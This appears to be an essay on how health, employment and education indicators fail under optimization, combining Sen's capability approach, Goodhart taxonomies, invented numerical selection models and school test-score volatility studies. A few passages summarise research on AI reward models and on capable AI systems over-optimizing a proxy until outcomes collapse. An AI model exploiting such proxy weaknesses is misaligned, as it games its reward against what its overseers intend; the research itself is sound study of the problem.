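# How health, employment and education indicators fail under weak and strong optimization

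## Functionings, capabilities and the ways a proxy fails

Governments and public programmes judge how people are doing by numbers such as blood readings, employment rates, test scores and certificates, and use those numbers to make decisions such as whether to fund a clinic or close a school. According to Goodhart's law, a number that tracks something worthwhile while people only watch it often stops tracking it once they try to raise it. Under the capability approach, a framework in economics and philosophy, such numbers should track how free people really are to live in ways they have reason to value. Both ideas apply when someone raises a health, employment or education figure and expects people's lives to improve as a result.

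### Functioning and capability

The economist Amartya Sen introduced the idea of capability in a 1979 lecture and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, developed it further through the 1980s and 1990s. He was dissatisfied with the measures then in use, which judged a person's advantage by either goods or satisfaction. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) imagined a disabled man with a jolly disposition. The man has the same goods as others and is as contented as they are, so neither measure shows that he has trouble moving about. Sen used the term "basic capabilities" for what both measures miss: being able to move around, meet one's nutritional needs and take part in the life of the community. Giving everyone the same goods doesn't equalize these capabilities, because people differ a good deal in what they can do with the goods.

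A few years later Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, distinguished functionings from capabilities. A functioning is something a person actually does or is. A capability is the ability to achieve it, which makes it a kind of freedom. In *The Concept of Development*, Sen (1988) made this more formal by representing a life as a list with one entry per functioning (how well nourished, how literate, and so on). A person's capability is then the set of all the lists he or she could choose. The number of lists in the set is a poor guide to its value. If life *x* is better than *y*, and *y* is better than *z*, then a choice between *x* and *z* is better than a choice between *y* and *z*, though each offers two options.

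Sen's best-known illustration comes from health. Two people starve to the same degree, one because she is very poor and the other because his religion tells him to fast. Any measurement of their bodies would come out the same, but he could choose to eat and she couldn't.

For work, Sen borrowed an example from Marx, who pictured a future in which a man might hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon, rear cattle in the evening and criticize after dinner. Fishing on a given afternoon is a functioning, and being able to fish today and do something else tomorrow is a capability. A labour survey would count two people who were fishing as at work, even if one of them had no other way to eat.

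Sen lists being literate as one of the functionings, and the literacy rate is its indicator. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) give the realistic hypothetical of a law that keeps all boys and girls in school until eighteen to expand what they can think, imagine and plan. Whether it does so depends on what the capability literature calls conversion factors, the circumstances that let a person turn a formal possibility into a real one. People in some neighbourhoods may disapprove of girls staying at school that long, and some areas may have no school within reach. An enrolment count would include the pupils who attend but capture very little of what attendance makes possible for them.

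Although freedom is the goal, indicators record functionings, mostly because capability includes the lives a person could have chosen and didn't, which nobody can observe directly. A clinic can record a patient's weight, for example, but not the meals she was free to eat and turned down. Sen described a persistent conflict between relevance, which requires a measure to reflect the full complexity of living, and usability, which requires data a statistician can collect. He compromised too. To compare China with India, he used life expectancy (67 years against 55, on one estimate) and literacy (over two thirds against about a third). To study bias against women in India, he used death and illness rates, partly because those data were easier to get than figures on who eats what inside a family. He thought that concentrating on functionings was "to a great extent, right" for judging living standards,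 though not fully right, since losing options you wouldn't have taken is still some loss. In 1988 he conceded that extensive empirical use of capability sets might not be possible yet.

The Indian state of Kerala shows the limits of relying on a few good indicators. Sen noted that it ranked among the poorest Indian states by income per head but did better than any other on longevity and education. Yet it also seemed to have rather more illness than some other states. Part of that difference could be an artefact, since educated people with good clinics are more aware of their ailments, but according to the studies he cited, awareness didn't explain all of it. He warned that any assessment based on longevity, literacy and a handful of similar numbers would be crude.

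Two links connect an indicator to a capability, and either can break. The first, between indicator and functioning, breaks if a certificate doesn't reflect what its holder can do. The second, between functioning and capability, breaks if the holder has every skill the certificate is meant to show but no real choice about how to use it. Evidence about certificates and skills is fairly common, but evidence about choice is much scarcer. A study that measures only skills can't show whether freedom grew.

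### Four ways to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The social scientist Donald Campbell made a related claim, arguably earlier. He wrote that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it will attract "corruption pressures" and "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's claim is about people responding to the measure, while Goodhart's doesn't specify a mechanism and readers have since extended it to cover several.

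Garrabrant (2017) divided the mechanisms into four in *Goodhart Taxonomy* and later refined them in a paper with David Manheim. In their set-up, a regulator, meaning anyone who tries to improve a system, cares about a goal *G* but can see only a proxy *M*. Every possible state of the system has a value of *G* and a value of *M*. The regulator picks a threshold *c* and accepts only states in which *M* is at least *c*. A university does this when it admits everyone above a certain exam mark, and raising the mark applies more optimization pressure.

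**Regressional failure** requires only noise. In the model, *M* = *G* + error, and the error follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). States with a high *M* tend to have a high *G*, but they also tend to have a lucky error, so *G* tends to fall short of *M*. Suppose that luck accounts for half the variation in an exam's marks and that skill and luck are both normally distributed. A candidate who scores 20 points above the average mark is then expected to be 10 points above average in skill, and one who scores 40 above is expected to be 20 above. The gap between mark and skill is wider for the second candidate, but that candidate is still likely to be the more skilled. For this reason Garrabrant rates regressional failure as by far the most benign of the four. It is also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are not the same thing.

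**Extremal failure** occurs when optimization pushes a system into a region where the proxy relates to the goal differently than it did in the cases people observed. Garrabrant gives two examples. Humans evolved a taste for sugar when it was scarce and accompanied good nutrition, but now that sugar is abundant, the same taste makes them ill. Height helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

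Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In *model insufficiency*, one rule connects *M* and *G* everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version of it. *M* equals *G* plus a term that is negligible in the ordinary range and grows outside it. Someone who fits a straight line to the gentle part of a curve makes this mistake, and will be badly wrong further along. In a *change of regime*, the rule itself differs between ranges, so *G* = *M* + *x* when *M* is at most some value *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* when *M* is above *a*. A wind gauge behaves like this when the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for. Better analysis of ordinary data might have caught the missing term in model insufficiency. With a change of regime, a regulator could know the rule below *a* perfectly and still have no warning of what happens above it.

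**Causal failure** arises when the regulator raises the proxy by means other than advancing the goal. Garrabrant's example is a person who notices that tall people play basketball well and takes up basketball to grow taller. Its three forms in the joint paper differ in where the regulator intervenes.

- *Shared cause.* Some factor *X* drives both *M* and *G*, and the regulator sets *X* as high as it will go. Two school tests correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests; a teacher who trains everyone in test-taking removes that source of variation, and a mark on one test then tells you less about the other.
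- *Intermediary.* The goal affects *X*, and *X* affects the metric. The regulator sets *X* directly. Imagine an infection that causes fever, and a nurse who cools the patient with ice. The thermometer reading improves and the infection stays.
- *Metric manipulation.* The regulator sets *M* and touches nothing else. The nurse dips the thermometer in cold water, or (Manheim and Garrabrant's own example) a teacher changes the grades.

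Some of these failures are worse than others. Changing the grades does nothing for learning. Acting on a cause shared by the metric and the goal may do the goal some good, and the main damage is that the metric becomes a worse guide for the regulator's next decision. Extreme interventions can then achieve less than moderate ones.

**Adversarial failure** involves a second agent with its own aims. In the crudest case, an aspiring basketball player lies about his height. The model that Manheim and Garrabrant name after Campbell involves subtler manipulation. The regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus some other factor *X*. The agent knows this and filters the options before the regulator chooses, keeping those in which the *agent's* goal multiplied by *X* is large. Across all the options, that product may have no correlation with the agent's goal. But when the regulator picks options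 that score high on the metric, those options tend to have high *X*, and among the options the agent kept, high *X* comes with a high value of the agent's goal.

The joint paper separates such cases from those in which the regulator creates the trouble by offering an incentive. It uses the story of the British authorities in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, whereupon people bred cobras for the reward. (Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story as only supposedly historical.)

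### Selection and intervention

How a proxy fails depends partly on whether the regulator selects among existing cases or intervenes to change them. A school selects when it admits the applicants with the highest marks, and intervenes when it drills its pupils for the exam. Selection alone can't produce a causal failure, because it leaves every case unchanged. Garrabrant's clean example is choosing between computer programs by their performance on test inputs, which doesn't alter how well they run. A regulator who selects on a mistaken idea of the causes can still lose, but the loss comes from extra noise or from unexpected results at extreme values.

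The distinction between selection and intervention is hard to maintain with people. The admissions office only selects, but it has announced its criterion, so applicants intervene on their own marks. The office can't tell which scores came from years of reading and which from a crammer. Keeping the criterion secret might help, as Garrabrant suggests for employers who evaluate staff, but it's hard to see how a national examination could do the same.

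### Telling the failures apart

The remarks on how the categories differ yield three questions to put to any case.

1. Does an independent second measurement show the shortfall? If so, the failure may be regressional.
2. Does the relation between proxy and goal hold where high values arise naturally, but not where someone has produced them? That points to a causal failure.
3. Does the relation hold in the middle range but not at the extreme? That points to an extremal failure.

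The question about a second measurement is based on Garrabrant's advice to optimize with one proxy and estimate the true value with another whose error is independent. A shortfall on the second measurement does little by itself to identify a regressional failure, because a good second measurement would also expose a causal or extremal one. In a regressional failure, the shortfall is about as large as expected from ordinary noise, and cases with higher proxy values still do better on the second measurement. Independence is also hard to achieve, since two tests that reward the same drilled trick will agree with each other and both be wrong.

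Causal and extremal failure are easy to confuse in practice, because the most extreme proxy values are often the ones somebody worked hardest to produce. Cases that involve either intervention or extreme values, but not both, can help separate them. Extreme values aren't to blame if a modest intervention raises the proxy without changing the goal, and intervention isn't to blame if people whose extreme values arose without it do poorly on the goal. A study that covers only extreme interventions may not show whether the failure was causal, extremal or a mixture.

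Adversarial failure has no separate question because the term describes who caused the failure, and the failure itself takes one of the other forms. Manheim has made this point in reply to a critic.

### Objections to the categories

That critic argued in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law, which is popularly understood to mean that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose that taller basketball players are better on average at every height. Height was a decent but imperfect guide to ability before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a guide among the very tall. Selecting on height misses the best players only because height is an imperfect measure of ability, as we should expect. The critic would keep the term for failures "over and above" this irreducible error, but accepts that people underestimate how far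 even strongly correlated quantities diverge at the top.

The critic first objected that adversarial failure is too broad a category to be useful, then partly withdrew the objection, accepting the category but wanting it subdivided. One division would separate incentives whose best outcome is the wrong one from incentives that go wrong only locally, as when a tax rate jumps at a certain income and people near the threshold arrange to stay under it. Another would identify agents who corrupt the reporting, such as executives who inflate earnings statements to collect a bonus.

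Manheim replied underneath. He agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and said the joint paper had acknowledged this. His later work on cases with several agents had been less successful than he hoped, but he stood by one result, that every such failure is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On the regressional point, he mostly referred the critic to the joint paper and to further posts on selection and control instead of arguing it.

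The critic seems right about the name, but the category is still necessary. Nobody can show that a programme failed by more than ordinary error without first estimating that error, the regressional shortfall. Some reported cases of Goodhart's law may turn out to involve only this shortfall.

### A hypothesis about pressure

Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the importance of all these effects depends on how much optimization power is directed at the proxy, and they expect artificial intelligence to supply more of it. Garrabrant has a small model of why the amount might matter. Each option is a point, with the proxy on the vertical axis and the goal on the horizontal. The two are correlated and normally distributed, except that no option outside a large circle is feasible. Someone draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. At first, drawing more points improves the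 result on both axes. With enough points, however, the boundary determines the result instead of the correlation, and the chosen option lies at the very top of the circle, where the proxy is at its maximum and the goal is only average.

This suggests the hypothesis that mild optimization mostly exploits noise, so its results are disappointing but still in the right direction, while strong optimization reaches extremes where the link between an indicator and people's real freedom breaks or even reverses. The circle model shows the link breaking but not reversing, because the goal falls back to its average but no lower. Showing a reversal requires something like the sugar example. The model's result also depends on the circular boundary. Without it, the bell-shaped cloud shows only regressional failure, however many points are drawn, though this can change if the goal or the error has heavier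 tails than a bell curve.

Evidence would count against the hypothesis if it showed that strong pressure never causes more than a regressional shortfall, or that a proxy breaks down under weak pressure. Causal failure is the most likely cause of a breakdown under weak pressure, because it doesn't require extreme values. For example, a teacher who changes a single mark from 48 to 52 raises the proxy by four points, well within the ordinary range, without the pupil learning anything.

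## A numerical model of rising selection pressure

Suppose a government has a large pool of possible employment policies. Each policy has a freedom value *G*, which is how much it adds to people's real freedom, and an indicator value *M*, such as the employment rate it produces. The average policy scores 0 on both. The government can see only *M*, so it takes *n* policies from the pool and adopts the one with the highest *M*. This is best-of-*n* selection, and a larger *n* means more optimization pressure. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the mechanisms work, not to estimate the effects of real programmes.

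### Selection with ordinary noise

Let *M* = *G* + *ε*, where *ε* is noise. *G* and *ε* are independent, and both are standard normal (average 0, standard deviation 1), so each of them exceeds 3 in only about one in 740 cases.

If a policy scores *M* = 4, its *G* and *ε* must add up to 4. The two have the same distribution, so neither is likelier to be the larger, and each has an expected value of 2. The same argument works for any score, which gives

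E[*G* | *M*] = *M*/2.

The usual regression formula gives the same result. The covariance of *G* and *M* is 1 and the variance of *M* is 1 + 1 = 2, so each extra unit of *M* predicts an extra half unit of *G*. The correlation between them is 1/√2, or about 0.707.

The government now chooses the highest-scoring of 100 policies. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, and *M* has a standard deviation of √2, so the expected winning score is 2.51 × 1.414 = 3.55. On average, half of that, 1.77, is *G*, and the other half is luck. This even split holds at every *n* because the government chooses on *M* alone. Once we know a policy's score, we learn nothing more about how it divides from the fact that the policy won.

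With 10 options the expected *G* of the winner is 1.09, and with 100,000 it is 3.10. The gap between *M* and *G* grows by the same amount but, as with the exam marks, a higher score still means a better choice on average. This is why *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing the option with the largest proxy value when regressional failure is the only problem. If the government could see *G* directly, its expected *G* from 100,000 options would be 4.38. Relying on the indicator gives it 29 per cent less, and that percentage is the same at every *n*.

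The split is even only because the goal and the noise have equal variance. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), which compares Goodhart's law with measurement in physics, gives the general result. When the number of options *n* is large, the gain in the proxy grows roughly as √(2 ln *n*). A share *ρ*² of that gain is genuine and 1 − *ρ*² is noise, where *ρ* is the correlation between proxy and goal. The paper calls the noise share "pure gaming", which is a poor name because nobody in this model has gamed anything. The gain grows very slowly with *n*, and going from 10 options to 100,000 slightly less than triples the winning score.

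### One policy in 10,000

In the next version of the model, one policy in 10,000 is coercive and forces people into whatever job is nearest. Such a policy scores *M* = 8 because nearly everyone ends up employed, but its *G* is −3. An ordinary policy reaches *M* = 8 only about once in 130 million draws.

The overall correlation barely changes, falling from 0.707 to 0.704. The coercive policy contributes 8 × (−3) ÷ 10,000 = −0.0024 to the average product of *M* and *G*, which falls from 1 to 0.9975. The variance of *M* rises from 2 to 2.0062 and the variance of *G* from 1 to 1.0008, so the new correlation is 0.9975 ÷ √(2.0062 × 1.0008) = 0.704. An analyst who studied 1,000 policies in detail would have about a 90% chance of finding no coercive ones.

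Best-of-*n* selection is far more sensitive. The chance that at least one coercive policy is among the *n* options is

*q* = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)*ⁿ*.

If one is present, it almost always wins, so the expected *G* of the winner is (1 − *q*) times the noise-only value, plus *q* times −3. For *n* = 1,000, *q* is 0.095, which gives 0.905 × 2.29 − 0.095 × 3 = 1.79.

| Options (*n*) | Expected *G*, noise only | Chance that a coercive policy is among the options | Expected winning *M*, coercive policy included | Expected *G* of the winner, coercive policy included |
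|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 2.18 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 3.59 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 4.91 | 1.79 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63.2% | 7.06 | −0.89 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | over 99.9% | 8.00 | −3.0 |

*Illustrative figures for an invented pool of policies.*

Expected *G* peaks at about 1.9 when the government compares around 400 policies, and it drops below zero at a little over 6,000. The indicator, *M*, rises throughout. Its largest jump in the table, from 4.91 to 7.06, comes as *G* falls sharply, so a government watching only *M* would think this was its best search yet. At *n* = 10,000, *G* averages −0.89, but just over a third of the time the government gets an excellent policy with a *G* of about 2.7, and otherwise it gets the coercive one.

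Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of extremal failure a change of regime. In the ordinary range, each unit of *M* corresponds to half a unit of *G*, which would imply a *G* of 4 at *M* = 8, but the actual value is −3.

The rarer the coercive policy is, the more options it takes to cause the collapse. If it were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, it would take about 100 times as many. The policy's score also matters. If it scored only *M* = 3, about one ordinary policy in 60 would beat it. A large search would nearly always include one of those better policies, and a small search would probably not include the coercive policy at all, so it would never win more than about two times in a thousand, whatever the *n*. Stronger selection therefore screens out bad policies with middling scores, and the dangerous ones are those that score higher than ordinary policies can.

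### Raising the indicator directly

So far the government has only chosen among policies. It could also take one policy and raise its *M* without changing *G*, for instance by counting people on short training courses as employed. This is a causal failure, and it occurs however small the increase in *M*. Data on ordinary policies suggest that *G* should rise by 0.5 when *M* rises from 0 to 1, and by 4 when *M* rises from 0 to 8. Reclassifying people adds nothing to *G* in either case.

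As pressure increases, *G* rises and then collapses in the pool with the coercive policy, but stays flat from the first unit of pressure with the relabelled policy. If the relabelling route also takes away some of people's freedom, *G* falls from the first unit. Early gains followed by a decline are therefore evidence against a purely causal explanation.

Relabelling is a causal failure within each office, but it also adds noise to later selection if offices inflate their figures by different amounts. If those amounts are unrelated to *G* and have a variance of 1, the variance of *M* rises from 2 to 3, and the share of a winning score that reflects *G* drops from a half to a third. If every office inflates its figures by the same amount, the ranking of policies doesn't change.

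### A limit on what is feasible

Garrabrant's circle model produces a rise and fall without any coercive policy. It allows only points where *M*² + *G*² < *r*², for some large radius *r*.

If *M* is rescaled so that it also has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation stays at 0.707, the expected *G* for a given *M* would normally be 0.707 × *M*. With *r* = 5, that line meets the circle at about *M* = 4.1 and *G* = 2.9. Beyond that point the circle forces *G* down. The highest feasible *G* is 2.2 at *M* = 4.5, 1.0 at *M* = 4.9, and 0 at *M* = 5, where it is the only feasible value. Reaching values of *M* close to 5 would take billions of draws, because almost no options are there.

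A fixed budget could create such a boundary. A school has limited hours, and gaining the last few points on an exam may take all of them, leaving none for anything else the school does for its pupils.

### When the noise has a heavy tail

Bell-curve noise is light-tailed, so very large errors are extremely rare. A variable is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Incomes, for example, are heavy-tailed. One person in a room can earn more than everyone else there combined, which doesn't happen with height.

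How a policy reaches a very high score depends on the tail of the error distribution. Take *M* = 8 again, and compare a policy with *G* = 4 and *ε* = 4 to one with *G* = 0 and *ε* = 8. With normal noise, the first is about nine million times as likely, because a single error of 8 is far rarer than two moderate deviations of 4. Suppose instead that the density of large errors falls as the inverse fourth power of their size. An error of 8 is then only 16 times rarer than an error of 4, while a *G* of 4 is still about 3,000 times rarer than a *G* of 0. The second policy is now nearly 200 times as likely as the first, so a top score is evidence of a huge error.

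*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models selection as keeping only options with *M* above a threshold *t* and then raising *t*. It proves two results about the limit of this process, both of which assume that goal and error are independent and that the goal has a finite average.

- **Light-tailed error.** If Pr(*ε* > *t* + 1) ÷ Pr(*ε* > *t*) → 0 and the goal has no upper limit, then E[*G* | *M* > *t*] → ∞. In words, if each further unit of error becomes ever harder to get, then harder selection eventually yields as much *G* as anyone could ask for.
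- **Heavy-tailed error.** Suppose that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them nearly always accounts for it, and that the tail of *G* is sufficiently lighter: *tᵖ* × Pr(*G* > *t*) ÷ Pr(*ε* > *t*) → 0 for some *p* > 1. Then E[*G* | *M* ≥ *t*] → E[*G*]. The goal returns to its average.

They call the second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but it is only as bad as not selecting at all. As long as the error is independent of the goal, selecting for a high *M* can't push expected *G* below the pool's average. A policy with more *G* needs less luck to pass any threshold, so passing is never evidence of a low *G*. Independent heavy-tailed noise can erase all the gains from moderate selection, but it can't produce the −3.

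The theorems also cover training a language model with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, a common way to limit selection pressure. With heavy-tailed error, the penalty may achieve nothing, because the model can give a tiny probability, about *c*/*t*, to outputs with scores above *t*. This raises the average score by roughly *c*, while the measured departure shrinks towards zero as *t* grows.

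*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between *M* and *G* among the options with the top scores. When the goal and the noise are both normally distributed, the correlation goes to zero extremely slowly. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise follows a power law (its density falls as a fixed power of its size, *x*⁻*ᵝ*), the correlation turns negative. As selection tightens, expected *G* first rises, then drops sharply, and ends at its average without selection.

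Goal value and score are negatively correlated among options that clear the bar because, with power-law noise, worse options clear it by more on average. An option with goal value *g* needs noise of at least *m* − *g* to clear a bar at *m*, and if it does, it is expected to exceed the bar by (*m* − *g*)/(*β* − 2). With *β* = 5 and a bar at 3, an option with *g* = 0 that clears the bar is expected to exceed it by 1, and an option with *g* = 1 by two thirds.

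El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from the cases where the noise has a thick tail. For a correlation of *ρ*, the selected top fraction should be no smaller than √(1/*ρ*² − 1). That is about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent at 0.99. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule comes from an analysis of small errors, so it shouldn't be applied to a correlation as low as 0.707, where it would permit no selection at all. It also doesn't transfer between distributions. In one of their examples, where both goal and noise follow power laws, the harm begins only at about the top one in four million, and with normal noise it never begins.

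### Does a real proxy have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for an answer in two reward models, which are AI models that learn from people's choices to score a chatbot's responses. Developers use the scores as a proxy for what people want. The small model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the medium one, Starling, had 7 billion. Both scored strings of random text (30,000 in Starling's case), and Starling also scored 16,000 short passages that a chatbot had written.

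The small model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's on the chatbot's passages. Starling's scores on random text included more extreme values than a normal distribution would give, but showed no clear sign of a heavy tail. Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against a chatbot average of 0.33, but the chatbot would almost never have written it. They found no easy way to reach an enormous score, although they could search only a tiny fraction of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ or more possible strings.

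This is decent evidence that scores are light-tailed in two fairly small models. It is weaker evidence that the errors are light-tailed, since the researchers measured *M* and inferred the tail of *ε* from it. If the errors were both light-tailed and independent of the goal, harder optimization shouldn't reduce true quality, yet Leo Gao and colleagues had already found that it did. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, because whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score also tends to make it worse.

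### When the error depends on the goal

Selection can fail when the error depends on *G*, even if every error is light-tailed and the indicator is right on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which *G* is standard normal. The indicator is exact when *G* is below −1 or above 1, and in between it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. An excellent policy needs a *G* of 8 to score 8, which is almost impossible. A middling policy with a *G* near 1 needs an error of about 7, which is far more likely. The top scorers are therefore almost all middling, because the indicator is more accurate for excellent policies. The paper gives the limit of expected *G* as 0, but its set-up implies 1, because the policies nearest to 1 need the least luck. In either case, *G* stops growing.

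Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, set out to drop the independence assumption and defined the outcomes more carefully. The law is *benign* when the correlation fades but expected *G* still rises to its maximum, *weak* when expected *G* stays below some level short of the maximum, and *strong* when *G* goes to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had used "strong" for any negative correlation among the top scorers, so the case where expected *G* returns to its average is strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one. The table uses the 2025 definitions.

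| Goal | Error | Linked? | Expected *G* as selection grows | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | No | Keeps rising | Benign |
| Normal | Normal | Yes, jointly normal | Keeps rising at a different rate | Benign |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | No | Rises to a plateau | Weak |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | No | Rises, then returns to the average | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, larger where *G* is low | Yes | Falls to its minimum | Strong |

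For jointly normal goal and error, write *a* for the variance of the goal, *b* for the variance of the error and *c* for their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when *a* is greater than *b*, expected *G* grows in proportion to the threshold *m*:

E[*G* | *M* > *m*] ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

The sign depends on *a* + *c*, which is also the covariance between the indicator and the goal, freedom. So if the two are jointly normal and positively correlated, a higher indicator still predicts more freedom, however strong the selection. The relationship can reverse only if the joint distribution is not normal.

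In their last case, the goal is exponential with an average of 1, and low values of *G* come with large errors. As selection pressure rises, *G* goes to 0, its lowest possible value, whereas independent errors with the same heavy tail would return it to its average. Surprisingly, *G* reaches 0 faster when the error's tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier constructed a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of *G*, so by the usual statistics the indicator is equally good everywhere. Only the thickness of the error's tail varies, and it is greatest at the worst values of *G*. Expected *G* then falls without limit as selection pressure rises.

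The coercive policy belongs with these cases. Its error is 8 − (−3) = 11, and an error that large occurs only where *G* is very low. The limit theorems would not reveal the problem, because with billions of options a few ordinary policies would score above 8, with a *G* above 4, and the government would start choosing those. The example is benign in the limit but disastrous between roughly 10,000 and 100 million options, and no government will ever search more options than that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computer calculations suggest a similar rise, fall and second rise for one kind of skewed noise (log-normal), though they caution that the calculations may not be reliable.

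In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a reversal without any assumption about tails. They model an AI system that a designer scores on outcomes, using a proxy for what the designer wants. They assume that competently pursuing an unrelated goal is much worse than acting with no information at all, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, because most possible states of the world are nearly worthless and only a competent agent can bring them about. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimizes the proxy does worse than the uninformed one unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the real goal. When capability is limited by the right amount, the same proxy produces valuable outcomes. This is the pattern the hypothesis predicts. But the result depends heavily on the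 assumption that competence at the wrong goal is so destructive, which is more plausible for a machine that can rearrange the world than for a ministry choosing between job schemes.

### Where social indicators depart from the models

Independence between errors and people's freedom is the assumption that health, employment and education figures are most likely to break. Bad luck on exam day is probably unrelated to how free a pupil is. But pressuring people to work raises the employment rate by taking away their option to refuse, so the error is large because freedom is low. The reassuring theorems assume independent noise, so they don't cover this case.

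The bell curve fits some errors better than others. The error in a school's average mark should be light-tailed because it combines hundreds of small accidents that mostly cancel out. Errors from falsified records don't cancel out this way. Many social indicators also have a ceiling, such as 100 per cent employment, which can help. If the invented indicator were capped at *M* = 4, coercive policies would tie with many good ones, and a random choice among the tied policies would have an expected *G* of about 2.0 however large *n* became.

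All the selection models assume a fixed pool, but people respond to being measured. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a small version of this problem, in which a recommendation system changes its user's tastes. They scored 100,000 possible algorithms with a measure that underestimated how quickly the user would get hooked. Across the whole set, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. The algorithm with the best measured score produced an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best available produced 56,539. The simulation shows that choosing the top scorer can give a terrible result even when the measure correlates well with the goal, though they don't present it as compelling evidence about real systems.

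It is also unclear which value of *n* describes a real government. A ministry that compares a dozen proposals is at the top of the first table, where selection does almost no harm even from the pool that includes the coercive policy. But if 1,000 local offices each try ten ways of raising their figures, and head office makes them all copy the most successful one, the government has searched 10,000 options, perhaps without anyone involved thinking of it as a large search.

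Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, point out that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because finding the tail of the error requires knowing the goal. They are writing about general-purpose AI, and conclude that strong failure is a plausible default there and that developers need a limit on optimization. The theorems don't go that far because, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, they cover particular families of distributions, and nobody has shown which family a real indicator belongs to. The breaking point is just as hard to locate when the goal is capability, since nobody can observe capability directly. A larger random sample of policies wouldn't help a government much, since only one in 10,000 matters here. The government would learn more by checking, by some means other than the indicator, how the few highest-scoring policies affect the people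 under them.

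## Schools and hospital patients chosen for extreme scores

In the selection model, every policy's score contained the same amount of noise, but a school that tests few pupils has a noisier average than one that tests many. A government that rewards the highest averages will therefore reward many small schools, even if they teach no better than large ones. Similarly, a programme that looks for the people with the most hospital admissions will find many of them in the middle of an unusually bad few months.

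### Why small schools reach both extremes

If individual scores have a standard deviation of *σ*, the average of *n* pupils drawn at random has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*, so testing four times as many pupils halves the chance variation in the average. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) traces this formula to Abraham de Moivre's work of 1730 and gives several examples of people who went wrong by ignoring it. One example is a map of kidney cancer in the United States. The counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural, and often next to each other, so clean air and fresh food are a poor explanation for the low rates. Rates vary more by chance where few people live, and in a county of 100 people a single death is enough to move the county from the lowest group to the highest.

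Wainer and a colleague, Harris Zwerling, found the same pattern in fifth-grade reading scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. The 50 smallest schools, about 3 per cent of the total, included six of the 50 highest-scoring schools and nine of the 50 lowest-scoring. If size made no difference, there should have been one or two in each group. Across all the schools, Wainer saw no apparent relation between size and performance, but someone who studied only the best schools might conclude that pupils do better in small ones.

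### Lucky schools in North Carolina

In *Volatility in School Test Scores*, Kane and Staiger (2002) worked out how much of a school's score was luck. They used maths and reading results from nearly 300,000 North Carolina pupils in grades three to five, from 1993 to 1999, and rescaled the scores so that the variance across all pupils was 1. Within an average school, the variance in fourth-grade maths was 0.87, so two pupils from the same school differed nearly as much as two pupils from anywhere in the state.

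The average American elementary school had 68 pupils in a grade. The pupils change each year, and chance differences in who enrols give the school's average score a variance of 0.87/68, or 0.013. That was 14 to 15 per cent of the total variance in average scores, roughly 0.09, among schools of about this size. Because school averages lie close together, this was enough to make the 95 per cent confidence interval for one of these schools run from about the 25th percentile to the 75th.

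Scores also move for reasons unrelated to the number of pupils, such as a flu outbreak, a disruptive child or a dog barking outside on the day of the test. Kane and Staiger couldn't observe these events, so they checked whether changes in scores lasted. A school whose score rises because of a one-off event should fall back the next year. If every change were temporary, the correlation between one year's change and the next would be −0.5, and if every change lasted, it would be 0. Multiplying the observed correlation by −2 therefore gives the temporary share of the changes. From this they estimated how much of the variance between schools was temporary, whether from the draw of pupils or from other one-off events.

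| Combined reading and maths measure | Smallest fifth of schools (28 pupils on average) | Middle fifth (56 pupils) | Largest fifth (104 pupils) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in one year | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Average gain by the same pupils since the year before | 58% | 49% | 29% |
| Change in the average score from one year to the next | 79% | 73% | 73% |

*Temporary share of the variance between schools, as estimated by Kane and Staiger.*

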